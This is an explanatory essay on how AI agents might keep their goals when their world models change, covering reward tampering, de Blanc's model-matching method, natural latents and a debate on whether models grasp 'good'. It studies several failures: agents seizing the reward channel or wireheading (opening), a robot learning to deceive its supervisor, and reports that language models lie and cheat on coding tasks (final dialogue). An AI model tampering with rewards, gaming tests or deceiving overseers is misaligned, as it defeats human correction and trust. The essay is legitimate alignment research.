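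*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent can't learn from its rewards that interfering with them is wrong. Suppose a heating agent doesn't know whether its reward depends on the warmth of the room or on the number that reaches its computer. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards throughout training. The agent then heats the thermometer with a lamp. If a high number arrives while the room is cold, that is evidence against the first hypothesis. If the designers notice and send a low number instead, the second hypothesis still fits, because the agent did receive a low number. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, and an agent that takes it seriously has a reason to seize control of whatever sends the number.

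Cohen and colleagues' argument rests on a few assumptions and concerns an agent that learns what its goal is and plans to achieve it. It doesn't show that every system trained with rewards would tamper, because such systems may end up pursuing something other than reward.

Tampering also requires a different remedy than a badly written objective does. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classifies wireheading as the kind of reward hacking that interferes with the observation channel. Designers can deal with other kinds by specifying the task more carefully, but preventing wireheading requires that the system doesn't control its reward signal and can't gain control of it. Wireheading has become more relevant to language models because developers increasingly use the models' own evaluations in training.

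In Armstrong's 2020 account, tampering is a case of splintering. Suppose the sorting robot has a detector for each of five features of rubes and bleggs, including colour, shape and metal. A full model then has ten features, five for the objects and five for the detectors' reports. Throughout training, an object was red whenever the colour detector reported red, so a reward for red objects was indistinguishable from a reward for reports of red. The two rewards differ once the robot can put a red filter over its camera. If the robot compares this possibility with a model of its training, it will find two natural refactorings that conflict. It can then ask for more information or follow a standing rule against tampering before it touches the camera.

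This is much better than finding out by experiment, but it works only if the robot represents objects separately from reports about them. AIXI doesn't have to make that distinction, since its programs only need to predict the reports.

The warning also leaves unclear which reward the designers meant. They could add training examples in which the detector is wrong and the reward depends on the true colour. These would be evidence against "maximise reports of red" but not against "maximise what the supervisor believes", and a robot that learned the second rule might deceive the supervisor instead. Every link between the objects and the reward allows another interpretation like this. If the designers specify that the goal is about the objects themselves, it is again a goal about the outside world, and they have to state it in terms of some model.

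### A goal for every possible model

De Blanc described a way to prepare an agent for new models. The programmer specifies a utility function on one ontology that people understand, and a procedure translates it into every other ontology before anyone switches the agent on, so the agent has a complete goal from the start. The programmer must describe all the candidate ontologies beforehand, perhaps as one family with adjustable parameters.

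The translation would be hopeless for AIXI's programs, where diamond can be hidden in the thoughts of a simulated civilisation. Arbital therefore suggests a *transparent prior*, whose hypotheses are written in a language rich enough to explain any computable sequence of inputs but with a structure that a rule can search. In a language of causes and effects, for example, a rule could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This fixes the language but leaves the physics open. It could still fail in the same way as AIXI-atomic if the best hypothesis in that language simulates another program that has the diamonds buried inside it.

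Armstrong objects more generally to starting from an ideal space of hypotheses and having the agent approximate it. One of his complaints is that AIXI treats the move from classical to quantum programs as an ordinary update, so it has no particular reason to become cautious or ask for help, as he thinks an agent should when its reward splinters.

He also thinks the ideal space can be both too large and too small. A goal for every possible universe is harder to specify than one for ours, and ours might still contain something the space leaves out, such as time travel or a physical process that no ordinary computer could reproduce. AIXI's hypotheses leave out AIXI itself and any other agent like it because, as Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI considers only computable environments and is not computable. Researchers have since extended the theory to allow for this.

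His main objection concerns missing features. Suppose the sorting robot learned its job before anyone knew that rubes contain palladium. Once people know about the metal, they can write a Bayesian model that includes it from the start, with some probability that the reward was for palladium and some that it was for redness. Armstrong accepts that people can always do this in retrospect but calls it misleading, because the robot lacked the feature and had to work out what to do when it appeared.

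### Can uncertainty about the goal do the same work?

A Bayesian could reply that AIXI is the wrong example, because it maximises a fixed quantity. An agent could instead have a rich prior over goals as well as over worlds, and favour plans that do well on the goals it considers likely.

Such an agent would notice when a change of model mattered. In the factory example, each of 100 objects can be red or smooth but not both, and "count red" and "count smooth" are equally likely to be right. Asking which is right before acting would raise the expected score from 50 to 100, so the answer is worth 50.

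Decision theorists call this quantity the *value of perfect information*. It is also Armstrong's measure of splintering, as long as the weights on the candidate rewards add up to 1. His complaint that nothing special happens at the transition therefore applies to AIXI but not to every Bayesian agent.

A reader of the Arbital page raised a related objection and reported that Nick Bostrom had raised it independently. The reader argued that AIXI-atomic fails because its designers defined diamond by hand, which nobody expects to work for realistic goals. An agent that had learned what "programmer" refers to could relearn this by the same method after learning new physics. More probably, its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust automatically along with its beliefs about physics.

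This seems right about AIXI-atomic. A concept of diamond learned from jewellery, drill bits and chemistry lessons would not disappear because carbon atoms turned out to have parts. But the reader agreed that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem. An agent that learns entirely from percepts could still take "diamond" to refer to the percepts, as Cohen and colleagues argue.

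The Bayesian reply also depends heavily on the prior over goals, and therefore on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Switching languages can add the length of an interpreter to a program, and a 100-bit interpreter could change the program's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. In prediction, enough data can usually overcome even a difference this large, because programs that predict badly lose weight. But two goals that agree about every familiar situation make the same predictions about the training data, so their relative weights don't change from the prior.

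A prior can include every computable environment and still be unsafe. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives two such priors that cause AIXI to misbehave drastically. More experience doesn't necessarily correct this, because AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it avoids. If its prior makes a useful action look disastrous, it may never try that action and learn that it is useful.

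A rich prior over goals could therefore achieve much of what Armstrong wants, provided it gives reasonable weight to the right goal and the agent can ask questions. His problem of missing features remains, because a real agent has limited memory and can't start with every feature it will ever need. Someone also has to choose the weights, which for the diamond maximiser means deciding which structures in a quantum model are likely to be what people meant by "carbon". De Blanc's translation procedure has to identify those structures too.

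## Translating a goal by matching two models

De Blanc's procedure finds old structures in a new model by comparing how the two models behave, so nobody has to know what the states in either model represent. If a new state produces the same sensor readings as an old state and responds to the agent's actions in the same way, it gets the old state's score.

### Models that can simulate each other

The method applies to *finite state models*. Such a model has a finite list of hidden states that the agent doesn't observe directly. On each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. Chance may play a part in both. Two kinds of table describe the model completely:

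- For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state.
- An output matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

T₀ and A₀ belong to the old model, and T₁ and A₁ belong to the new one. To translate a utility function U on the old states, de Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can send a new state to a mixture of old states, such as 70% of one and 30% of another. The translated utility function is U∘φ, which gives each new state the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by their shares in the mixture.

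He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so renaming the states should make no difference. If the models are identical apart from names, φ should pair their states one to one, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to a one-to-one pairing. He expects near matches in practice because both models describe the same reality.

His test for a good match comes from computer science, where *bisimulation* means that each of two systems can simulate the other. The test also needs a map from old states to new ones, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. To predict an action's effect in the new model, we can translate the new state into old terms with φ, apply the old transition matrix and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The combined operation φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The sensor readings should agree too, so A₀φ should be close to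 A₁. Both conditions should also hold in the other direction, when the new model simulates the old one.

De Blanc measures closeness by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If the true probabilities of the outcomes are pᵢ and the predicted ones are qᵢ, the divergence is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ).

A perfect prediction costs 0. If an outcome is certain and the prediction gave it a probability of one half, the cost is 1 bit. At a quarter it is 2 bits, and at zero it is infinite. The method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

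Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where each D adds up the divergences for all the starting states. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in the two output terms, so the matrix sizes don't fit together, but his description in words gives this version.)

In a forum thread about Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one reader asked why de Blanc had chosen this measure, since D(p ‖ q) generally differs from D(q ‖ p). The reader worried that an AI might behave erratically when it changed ontologies. The formula partly addresses the asymmetry, because it includes both directions of simulation and its total stays the same if the two models swap places. But de Blanc doesn't explain why this measure is better than others.

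### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to walk through an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc thinks the agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor. He allows, as a more strained reading, that it might stop one cell short, because that cell is three moves from the left wall, as the old right end was. Both descriptions of the goal fit the same cell in the old model but different cells in the new one.

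His program started from random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the cost, a method called hill-climbing. The best φ it found matched the cells as follows.

| New cell | Matching old cells | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second cell from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) and 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
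| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal transfers exactly, with utilities (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). But this is an easy case, because the agent gets a unique sensor reading at the right end. Its designers could have written the goal as "see the right end", which would have needed no translation. De Blanc developed the method for goals that go beyond sensor readings, so a better test would use one of the inner cells, which all look alike.

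De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting state, but his matrices show that this holds at the ends and fails for the middle cell. A round trip from the middle cell returns to it with probability 0.276, and ends in the second cell with probability 0.360 and in the fourth with probability 0.355.

### What half a utility means

Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left. The same φ then gives utilities (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0), so the middle cell is worth about half as much as the second.

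The value of the middle cell depends on why somebody wanted the agent in the second cell, so 0.503 is not the probability that the middle cell is the place the old goal referred to. If the reason was a light switch beside the second cell, the middle cell is worth 0. If the agent only had to stand somewhere on the left without blocking the door at the end, the middle cell might be worth 1. De Blanc's φ depends only on the two models, so it is the same for every goal and can't reflect these reasons.

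The number also doesn't show that other maps fit almost as well. De Blanc doesn't report the total mismatch for his maps, but it works out to about 9.9 bits from his matrices. If φ instead sends the middle cell entirely to the old second cell, a suitable partner map brings the total to about 10.5 bits. By symmetry, sending the middle cell entirely to the old third cell gives the same total. These three choices of φ give the middle cell utilities of 0.503, 1 and 0, and agree about the other four cells. An agent that compared them would find that its goal was underdefined only at the middle cell. An agent that kept only the best-fitting map would treat 0.503 like any other utility.

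So the method's output doesn't show the ambiguity, although the search could reveal it. Arbital recommends that an agent with several possible matches ask its programmers rather than maximise a probability-weighted mixture of the matches, especially when they favour different actions. In the corridor, the agent can go to the second cell while that cell is free. If a trolley blocks it and walking to the middle cell uses up battery, the agent needs to know whether the middle cell is worth anything. To ask, the agent must also be able to find its programmers in the new model. Arbital gives the example of an agent whose goal system defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms, but whose new model contains only quantum fields.

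### Limits of the method

De Blanc tested his method only on the corridor. His program found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves, and the φ he published is the best from ten runs. Two agents with the same goal and the same pair of models could therefore translate that goal differently if their searches started from different places.

The method doesn't scale to large models either, as de Blanc acknowledges. Each map for the corridor has only 20 entries. A model with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, so a map between two such models would have about 10¹⁸ entries. De Blanc leaves open how to match large models with internal structure, continuous models and models with time steps of different lengths. The method also works only if the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, because it uses their symbols to connect the two models.

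Another reader in the forum thread thought it was premature to look for a specific algorithm because changing ontologies involved so many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc said he wanted to raise the question, not settle it. His method does show that purely structural matching can translate some goals from one model to another, and the corridor example is simple enough to show where the method fails.

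### Rebinding a goal to parts of the world

The states in de Blanc's models are complete situations, but most goals are about particular things within a situation, such as diamonds. Arbital calls the task of reconnecting such a goal to a new model the *utility rebinding problem*. By common sense, an agent that learns nuclear physics should redefine carbon by its six protons and keep making diamonds, but AIXI-atomic can't do this. According to Arbital's page, nobody has even a candidate formula for rebinding. De Blanc's formula seems to be one, but only for models small enough to list state by state.

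One approach Arbital suggests is to search each new model for something that fits a description. A carbon atom, for example, might be described as a thing made of six particles of one kind, six of a second and six of a third, which shares particles of the first kind with four similar things arranged in a tetrahedron. The agent would repeat the search whenever its model changed. Its designers would have to know enough about how the model represents things to write the description.

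Bill Hibbard worked through a small version of this approach in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent first learns a model of its environment and then adopts a utility function that refers to "the environment variable" that its observations don't show. In his example exactly one variable fits that description, and he proves that the agent doesn't manipulate its observations. But he points out that a description may fail to match anything in the learned model, so each description amounts to an assumption about the world. A goal about John Smith's health works only if the agent can recognise both John Smith and health.

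Realistic agents may need to rebind their goals less often than the physics examples suggest. An agent designing an aeroplane would think about wings when it works on aerodynamics and about atoms when it works on materials. If most updates leave its model of wings intact, those updates don't require translating a goal about wings. According to Arbital, nobody has yet worked out how to combine probabilities across these levels, even with unlimited computing power.

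### Rescuing what people valued

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y inherits the value of X. For example, suppose people value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The article recommends that they conclude that warm things are as warm as they ever were and that warmth turned out to have parts, rather than despair because physics contains no basic property of heat.

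Arbital presents this as a recommendation about what to value, and concedes that logic doesn't force anyone to accept it. An agent would be consistent whether it stopped caring about warmth or cared about moving particles. The argument is for people who haven't settled on either, and Arbital suggests most of them would rather not end up valuing nothing.

The rule is about what things consist of, not which things are most similar. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had theorized that this fluid made warmth good. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, Arbital recommends that they go back to their original feeling about warmth and attach it to the motion of particles, rather than look for the most similar thing in the new physics, perhaps electricity. It recommends the same approach for someone who based morality on God's commands and then loses their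 faith, rather than looking for the closest thing to a God.

It is harder to say how far back to go. Arbital's example is Alice, who believes in private property and becomes confused when she realises that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. Her theory didn't depend on a factual mistake, so she could keep it and accept that the atoms she owns keep changing, or she could start again from her feelings about ownership and effort. Arbital gives arguments for both. People's explicit theories are often incoherent or cruel, but some of their best values, such as rights for all thinking beings, are also explicit theories and may have grown out of factual mistakes.

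The default rule can also give more than one answer, because it requires the value of X to survive but doesn't specify how to divide that value if X turns out to be two things. For example, people who valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing might learn that the two have different physical causes. They could then decide to value both, or the discovery could change how they feel about one of them.

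### When the structure matches and the value does not

The difference between matching things by behaviour and asking what they consist of matters when a copy behaves like the original. Suppose a care robot looks after an elderly woman over a video link. It can remind her to take her medicine and see whether she looks well. Its old model has two states, "she is well" and "she is ill", worth 1 and 0. Its new model adds a computer program that could produce the same pictures and respond to reminders as she does.

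The new model has four states, because either the woman or the program can appear on the screen, looking well or ill. De Blanc's φ maps these four states to the old model's two. The program looking well behaves exactly like "she is well", so the natural match gives it a value of 1. If the robot can switch the video link to the program, U∘φ gives the robot no reason not to. The new model distinguishes the woman from the program, but φ discards this distinction because nothing in the old model corresponds to it.

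Arbital's rule gives a better answer. The woman consists of cells, so the cells take her place in the robot's goal. The program doesn't, because she isn't made of it, even though it could replace her on the screen. This assumes that the robot's goal was about the woman. If the robot had learned to value whatever produces certain pictures, the program would qualify.

Suppose the robot discovers that the patient it cared about was a program from the beginning. By default, it should go on caring about her. The same program would not inherit that care if it had replaced a real woman, so the program's history makes the difference. That seems defensible, because shifting care to a replacement would leave the real woman without it. But Arbital's default doesn't settle whether a program can be well or ill.

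Matching behaviour can also miss value that is still there. If the woman has a stroke and can no longer speak or move, she will respond to the robot quite differently, but her health will matter as much as before.

### Later work on transferring rewards

Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed bisimulation much further, mostly so that an agent can reuse what it learned in one problem to solve another. They describe a problem as a *Markov decision process*, which has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to equivalent states with the same probabilities. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) explains that small changes to a system can destroy an exact match, so researchers use metrics of how far apart two states are. *MICo* (2021) reports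 that these metrics are hard to compute at large scale.

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, define such a metric for states in any two decision processes and prove bounds on how well a policy transfers from one to the other. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the bound on policy transfer to agents with different sets of actions by adding a map between the actions, which eases one of de Blanc's restrictions. But the bound contains the term

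|R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, g(a))|,

the difference between the reward for action a in one process and for its counterpart g(a) in the other. An agent in an ontological crisis has R₁ but not R₂, which is what it is trying to find. De Blanc's formula has to make do with transitions and sensor readings for this reason.

Work on *state abstraction* usually goes in the easier direction, from a detailed model to a coarse one. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) defines the reward for a coarse state as a weighted sum of the rewards for the detailed states it contains. If two detailed states have rewards of 1 and 0 and equal weight, the coarse state has a reward of 0.5. An agent whose model becomes more detailed has to work out the detailed rewards from the coarse one, and 0.5 could equally have come from 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5.

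Other methods assume that the two models have already been matched. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) transfers information between two models of a decision problem that use different variables, given a known map between them. In *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025) test actions in a coarse model that takes less computation, then test only the promising ones in a detailed model. They apply this to simulations of epidemics. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward is a weighted sum of outcomes and carries over between matching abstractions if the outcomes have the same weights in both. This would help an agent whose goal involves only outcomes that appear in both models, but the paper doesn't cover how to weight an outcome that appears only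 in the new one.

Vanessa Kosoy avoids translation in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, which studies agents that don't perceive their rewards directly. She defines a state by what the agent would observe after every possible course of action and assigns rewards to these states, so the rewards apply to any model that predicts observations. The agent must still be able to estimate the reward by experiment. In one of her examples, a robot sorts balls by weight without knowing whether gold or silver is heavier, but can find out by weighing one.

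This could help the care robot. If it could ever check whether the woman was really there, for instance by visiting her, its reward could depend on the answer. If no possible experiment could distinguish her from the program, the robot would have to get the same reward in both cases. Kosoy accepts this restriction because an agent can't learn about rewards that depend on undetectable differences. Her definition also has trouble when the agent is destroyed, because the agent can't then observe whether the people it was protecting survived.

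This still requires someone to state the goal in terms of experiments. Kosoy considers extending a goal from one familiar model, as de Blanc does, but sees no reason to expect de Blanc's φ to produce a reward of the right kind. For example, if a state is indistinguishable from a coin toss between two others, its reward must be the average of their rewards. She suggests choosing the simplest extension or averaging over many extensions weighted by simplicity, but leaves the question open.

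Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out how much a person's feedback leaves undetermined. They assume that a person values a course of events by its features:

value = Σ (strength of feature) × (how much the person likes it).

The person scores what she believes she saw, which may differ from what happened. Suppose the factory manager cares about redness and smoothness, with unknown weights r and s. Her scores for ordinary rubes and bleggs show only that r + s = 1. If she also scores a red, furred object and sees it correctly, that score determines r and s, and therefore the value of every combination of the two features.

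Lang and Forré use *ambiguity* to mean the set of value differences that the feedback can't rule out. The ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the person believes she has seen. This approach handles an unsettled case better than de Blanc's average does. If nobody has ever scored the corridor's middle cell and it counts as a feature of its own, the approach treats its value as unknown.

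Lang and Forré also prove that an AI can use its own features in place of the person's if a linear translation connects the two and agrees with what she believes about each observation. The proof assumes that the AI's features leave no ambiguity of their own and that the person already has definite preferences. Someone also has to find features that can be translated this way, and Lang and Forré point out that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use.

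## Concepts that different models share

Translating a goal would be much easier if some concepts appeared in every good model of the world. An agent whose goal used only those concepts could change its model and keep the same goal. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to work out which concepts these might be, starting by asking what people's values refer to.

### The pointers problem

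A *latent variable* is something that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. For example, we infer that there is a tree from the light that reaches our eyes. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that people mostly value latent variables in their own models. They care about trees and other people, not patterns of light, and they want a stranger to be happy, not just to look happy.

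A latent variable belongs to a particular model and may not match anything outside it. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If ghosts don't exist, an AI can't make them happy, and convincing the person that the ghosts are happy is not what the person wanted. An AI that plans with the person's model will predict badly wherever that model is wrong. If the AI uses a better model of its own, that model may not include the things the person values.

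Asking people doesn't solve this. Suppose an AI asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. Some of the worlds contain a genocide, but people notice it only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may then learn that people want to keep mass graves out of the news. It could ask people to rank its possible actions instead, but they can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may not fit into their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. Watching what people do also leaves gaps, because the AI can't infer from their choices how much they value the happiness of people they can't affect.

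Wentworth thinks some latent variables, though not all, have counterparts in the world. "Tree," for example, refers to a pattern that occurs in many places. Aliens with a very different model could notice the pattern, and notice that they can learn something about other trees by examining one.

### Two conditions for a shared concept

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn this idea into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob. To apply it to a change of model, we can treat Alice as the agent with its old model and Bob as the same agent with its new one. Both make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain those parts using different latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows Λᴮ could work out Λᴬ, whichever latent variable Bob uses.

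A latent variable Λ is *natural* over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: Λ explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other. Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ)·P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature is a good example of a concept that different models can share. If a gas is in equilibrium, we can measure its temperature in any region that isn't too small. Once we know the temperature, the exact motion of the molecules in one region gives us almost no information about their motion in a distant one.

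The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation. Alice can then guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of every Λᴮ Bob might use if and only if Λᴬ is natural.

For the first half of the proof, Λᴮ accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share. Either one alone determines Λᴬ, so Λᴬ is part of what they share, and Λᴮ must contain it. For the second half, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once we know X₁, learning it again tells us nothing more about X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so X₁ alone must determine Λᴬ. The same holds for X₂, which gives redundancy.

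Real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately. The *conditional entropy* H(Λ | X) measures in bits how much uncertainty about Λ remains once we know X. It is 0 if X settles Λ completely, and 1 if it leaves two equally likely options. The approximate version of the theorem is

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Here ε_red is the most uncertainty about Λᴬ that can remain after seeing only one of the two parts. ε_med is how far Λᴮ falls short of mediation, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence that de Blanc also used.

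### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose Alice flips a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias (the probability that it lands heads). Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. It satisfies redundancy approximately. If the bias is 0.7, each half will usually contain between 330 and 370 heads, so Alice can estimate the bias from either half to within about four percentage points.

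Bob describes the same coin by its shape, its weight distribution and how Alice throws it. If his description also makes the two halves independent, it must at least roughly determine the bias. A goal such as "choose the coin most likely to land heads" could therefore carry over from Alice's model to Bob's.

A finite number of flips can determine the bias only roughly, because the exact bias has infinitely many decimal places. To get a definite error, Wentworth and Lorell use a coarser variable, the median of a batch, which is whichever side came up more often. They take two batches of 1,000 flips and treat every bias as equally likely beforehand. Seeing only the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The bias has no mediation error, so it determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.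 The same calculation for two batches of 500 gives about 0.08 bits of uncertainty and a bound of about 0.16 bits.

These errors are averages, so a small error gives only limited reassurance when the translated concept is used in a goal. If a yes-or-no prediction fails once in a hundred cases, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.08 bits. A translated concept with an error that small would be accurate nearly all the time, but a strong optimiser might seek out the cases where it is wrong.

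### When the new model predicts differently

An agent usually changes its model because the new one predicts better. The assumption that Alice and Bob agree can still hold in such cases, because they only have to agree about X₁ and X₂. For example, classical and quantum physicists expect nearly the same readings from thermometers at opposite ends of an ordinary room, even though they disagree about atoms. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether a concept is likely to survive into theories that nobody has thought of yet.

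The guarantee doesn't cover situations where the models disagree. For example, we can recover Newton's mass from Einstein's quantities at low speeds, but the theorem doesn't determine whether rest mass or relativistic mass should replace it at high speeds.

The sorting robot has a similar problem. In its training batch, "rube or blegg" is natural over colour and shape. Either feature reveals the kind of object, and once the robot knows the kind, neither feature adds anything. If red eggs and blue cubes appear, colour no longer determines shape, and "rube or blegg" fails the redundancy condition. A robot that checked for naturalness could detect this failure, but someone would still have to decide how to classify the red eggs.

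*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) describes a subtler problem, which is that two models can approximately agree and still have very different natural latents. Suppose two files each contain a million random bits. In model A, the second file is an exact copy of the first, so the natural latent is the file's entire content. In model B, there is only a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that the second file is a copy, and otherwise the files are unrelated, so a natural latent would contain almost nothing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from A to B is only about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with a million. An agent that started with model B would be nearly certain of model A after seeing 60 bits match.

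One reader thought it might be right for concepts to change a lot when predictions change only a little, since a single clever experiment can decide between two theories of how the brain works. Another doubted that realistic agents trained on somewhat different data would make similar predictions with such different concepts. Both points are reasonable, but a designer still can't infer from a small change in an agent's predictions that its concepts have changed only a little.

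*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) offers a partial remedy. In its example, a forecaster averages several models of share prices. "Market conditions" may look natural in the average, because the forecaster can estimate them from half of the shares and use them to predict the rest. But one of the models may generate every price at random. The forecaster can expose this by giving that model more weight, since "market conditions" then no longer looks natural. The theorem implies that a latent variable is approximately natural in every model in the mixture if it stays approximately natural however the weights change.

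An agent moving between models could run this check on "temperature" by shifting weight from the old model to the new one. The agent needs the new model before it can run the check, so the check can confirm a translation but can't guarantee in advance that one will exist.

### Are "person" and "suffering" natural?

Many pairs of observables have no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if some fact can be recovered from each observable and accounts for everything they share. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that researchers have worked through too few examples and have been vague about how the mathematics applies to them. One reader suggested testing "chair". Stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common physically, and what unites them may just be that one person can sit on them.

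"Person" does better than "chair" in one respect. If X₁ and X₂ are two large groups of people, we can learn from either one what human bodies, languages and minds are typically like. Once we know this, studying one group tells us little more about the other. Aliens who studied people would probably arrive at a similar summary.

But that summary describes existing people, and a goal about persons may have to cover uploads and chimpanzees. If we add chimpanzees to both groups, we get a broader concept that could be just as natural. Even if both concepts are guaranteed to translate, we still don't know which one has moral weight. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work objected more generally that real agents have an enormous number of latent variables at many scales. To communicate or align an AI, we want to ignore nearly all of them, and naturalness isn't enough to identify the ones we care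 about.

Suffering doesn't easily meet the redundancy condition, which requires each of two separate observations to reveal it. When someone breaks a leg, her face and her words may both reveal her pain, but people can hide pain. *The Pointers Problem* emphasises that we care about what is happening inside things that look the same, such as whether a smile is really a grimace. A stranger's hidden suffering leaves few traces but matters just as much. Measurements of her brain at two different times might meet the condition better than her face and words, though this is a guess. Natural latents seem to suit the concepts we use for prediction better than some of those we use for valuing.

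### Tests on trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell expect different minds to converge on natural latents in practice. A natural latent contains the least information that a mediator can have, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use it. It also contains the most information that is available redundantly, so a system with unreliable inputs has a reason to track it. They cite two kinds of evidence that modern networks converge: engineers can merge separate networks into one, and researchers have found similarities between networks' internal representations.

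Merged models are weak evidence of shared concepts, because engineers usually merge models that began as copies of the same network. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared networks trained on pictures with networks trained on text. They looked at which items each network treated as close neighbours, and found that the agreement increased as the language models improved. But it reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they left open whether this was a strong or weak result.

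In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues tested translation more directly. They used networks that turn a passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Their method learned to convert one network's embeddings into another's without using any passage embedded by both, so, like de Blanc's map, it had to rely on structure. For some pairs of networks, the translated embeddings had an average similarity of up to 0.92 to the second network's own embeddings of the same passages, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

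This is good evidence that separately trained networks share a lot of structure. But these networks all learned from human writing, so the shared structure may come from the way people write rather than from the world. A high average similarity could also hide the loss of a rare distinction that a goal depends on, such as the difference between air and pure nitrogen in a diver's tank.

Networks that agree with each other may still disagree with people. In May 2026, researchers compared how AI models and human participants sorted things into everyday categories. Some models counted several vegetables as fruit, put "words" among vehicles and clothing, or classed harmless objects as weapons. People use categories like these in their goals, and the researchers showed that such mismatches could lead to harmful behaviour in later tasks.

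### A natural concept of good

If "good" were a concept that every capable mind converged on, designers might not need to translate each human value separately. Two AI safety researchers, davidad and Gabriel Alfour, debated this in *Dialogue* in January 2026. They used "natural abstraction" more loosely than Wentworth and Lorell use "natural latent", and did not specify the observables that the theorem would need.

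davidad argues that somewhere between the abilities of GPT-4 and those of Claude Opus 4.5, language models began to grasp what it means to be good, instead of just mirroring people's values. He thinks that the most efficient way to become strategically capable involves learning nearly all human concepts and finding more coherent versions of them. In Vals and davidad, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he goes further and considers it unlikely that language models scaled up to superintelligence would kill everyone.

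Alfour thinks no human or machine has found such a concept. In his view, people reason fairly well about morality close to their ordinary experience and badly elsewhere. Language models learn our understanding of good more easily than good itself, and they give contradictory answers depending on the prompt. He also finds that they regularly lie to him. davidad agrees that they often deceive users. He blames this partly on training that rewards cheating on coding tasks, and compares the models to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in the exam.

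Much of davidad's confidence comes from long conversations with language models, and he acknowledges that this will make some people suspicious. Alfour objects that such conversations also change the person having them, so the impressions they leave are poor evidence. davidad has better evidence from work on *emergent misalignment*, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated ways. He infers that good behaviour may spread in the same way. The experiments suggest that these models have a fairly unified concept of good and bad conduct. They don't show that a model trained on different data would form the same concept, or that the concept gives the right answers in unfamiliar cases.

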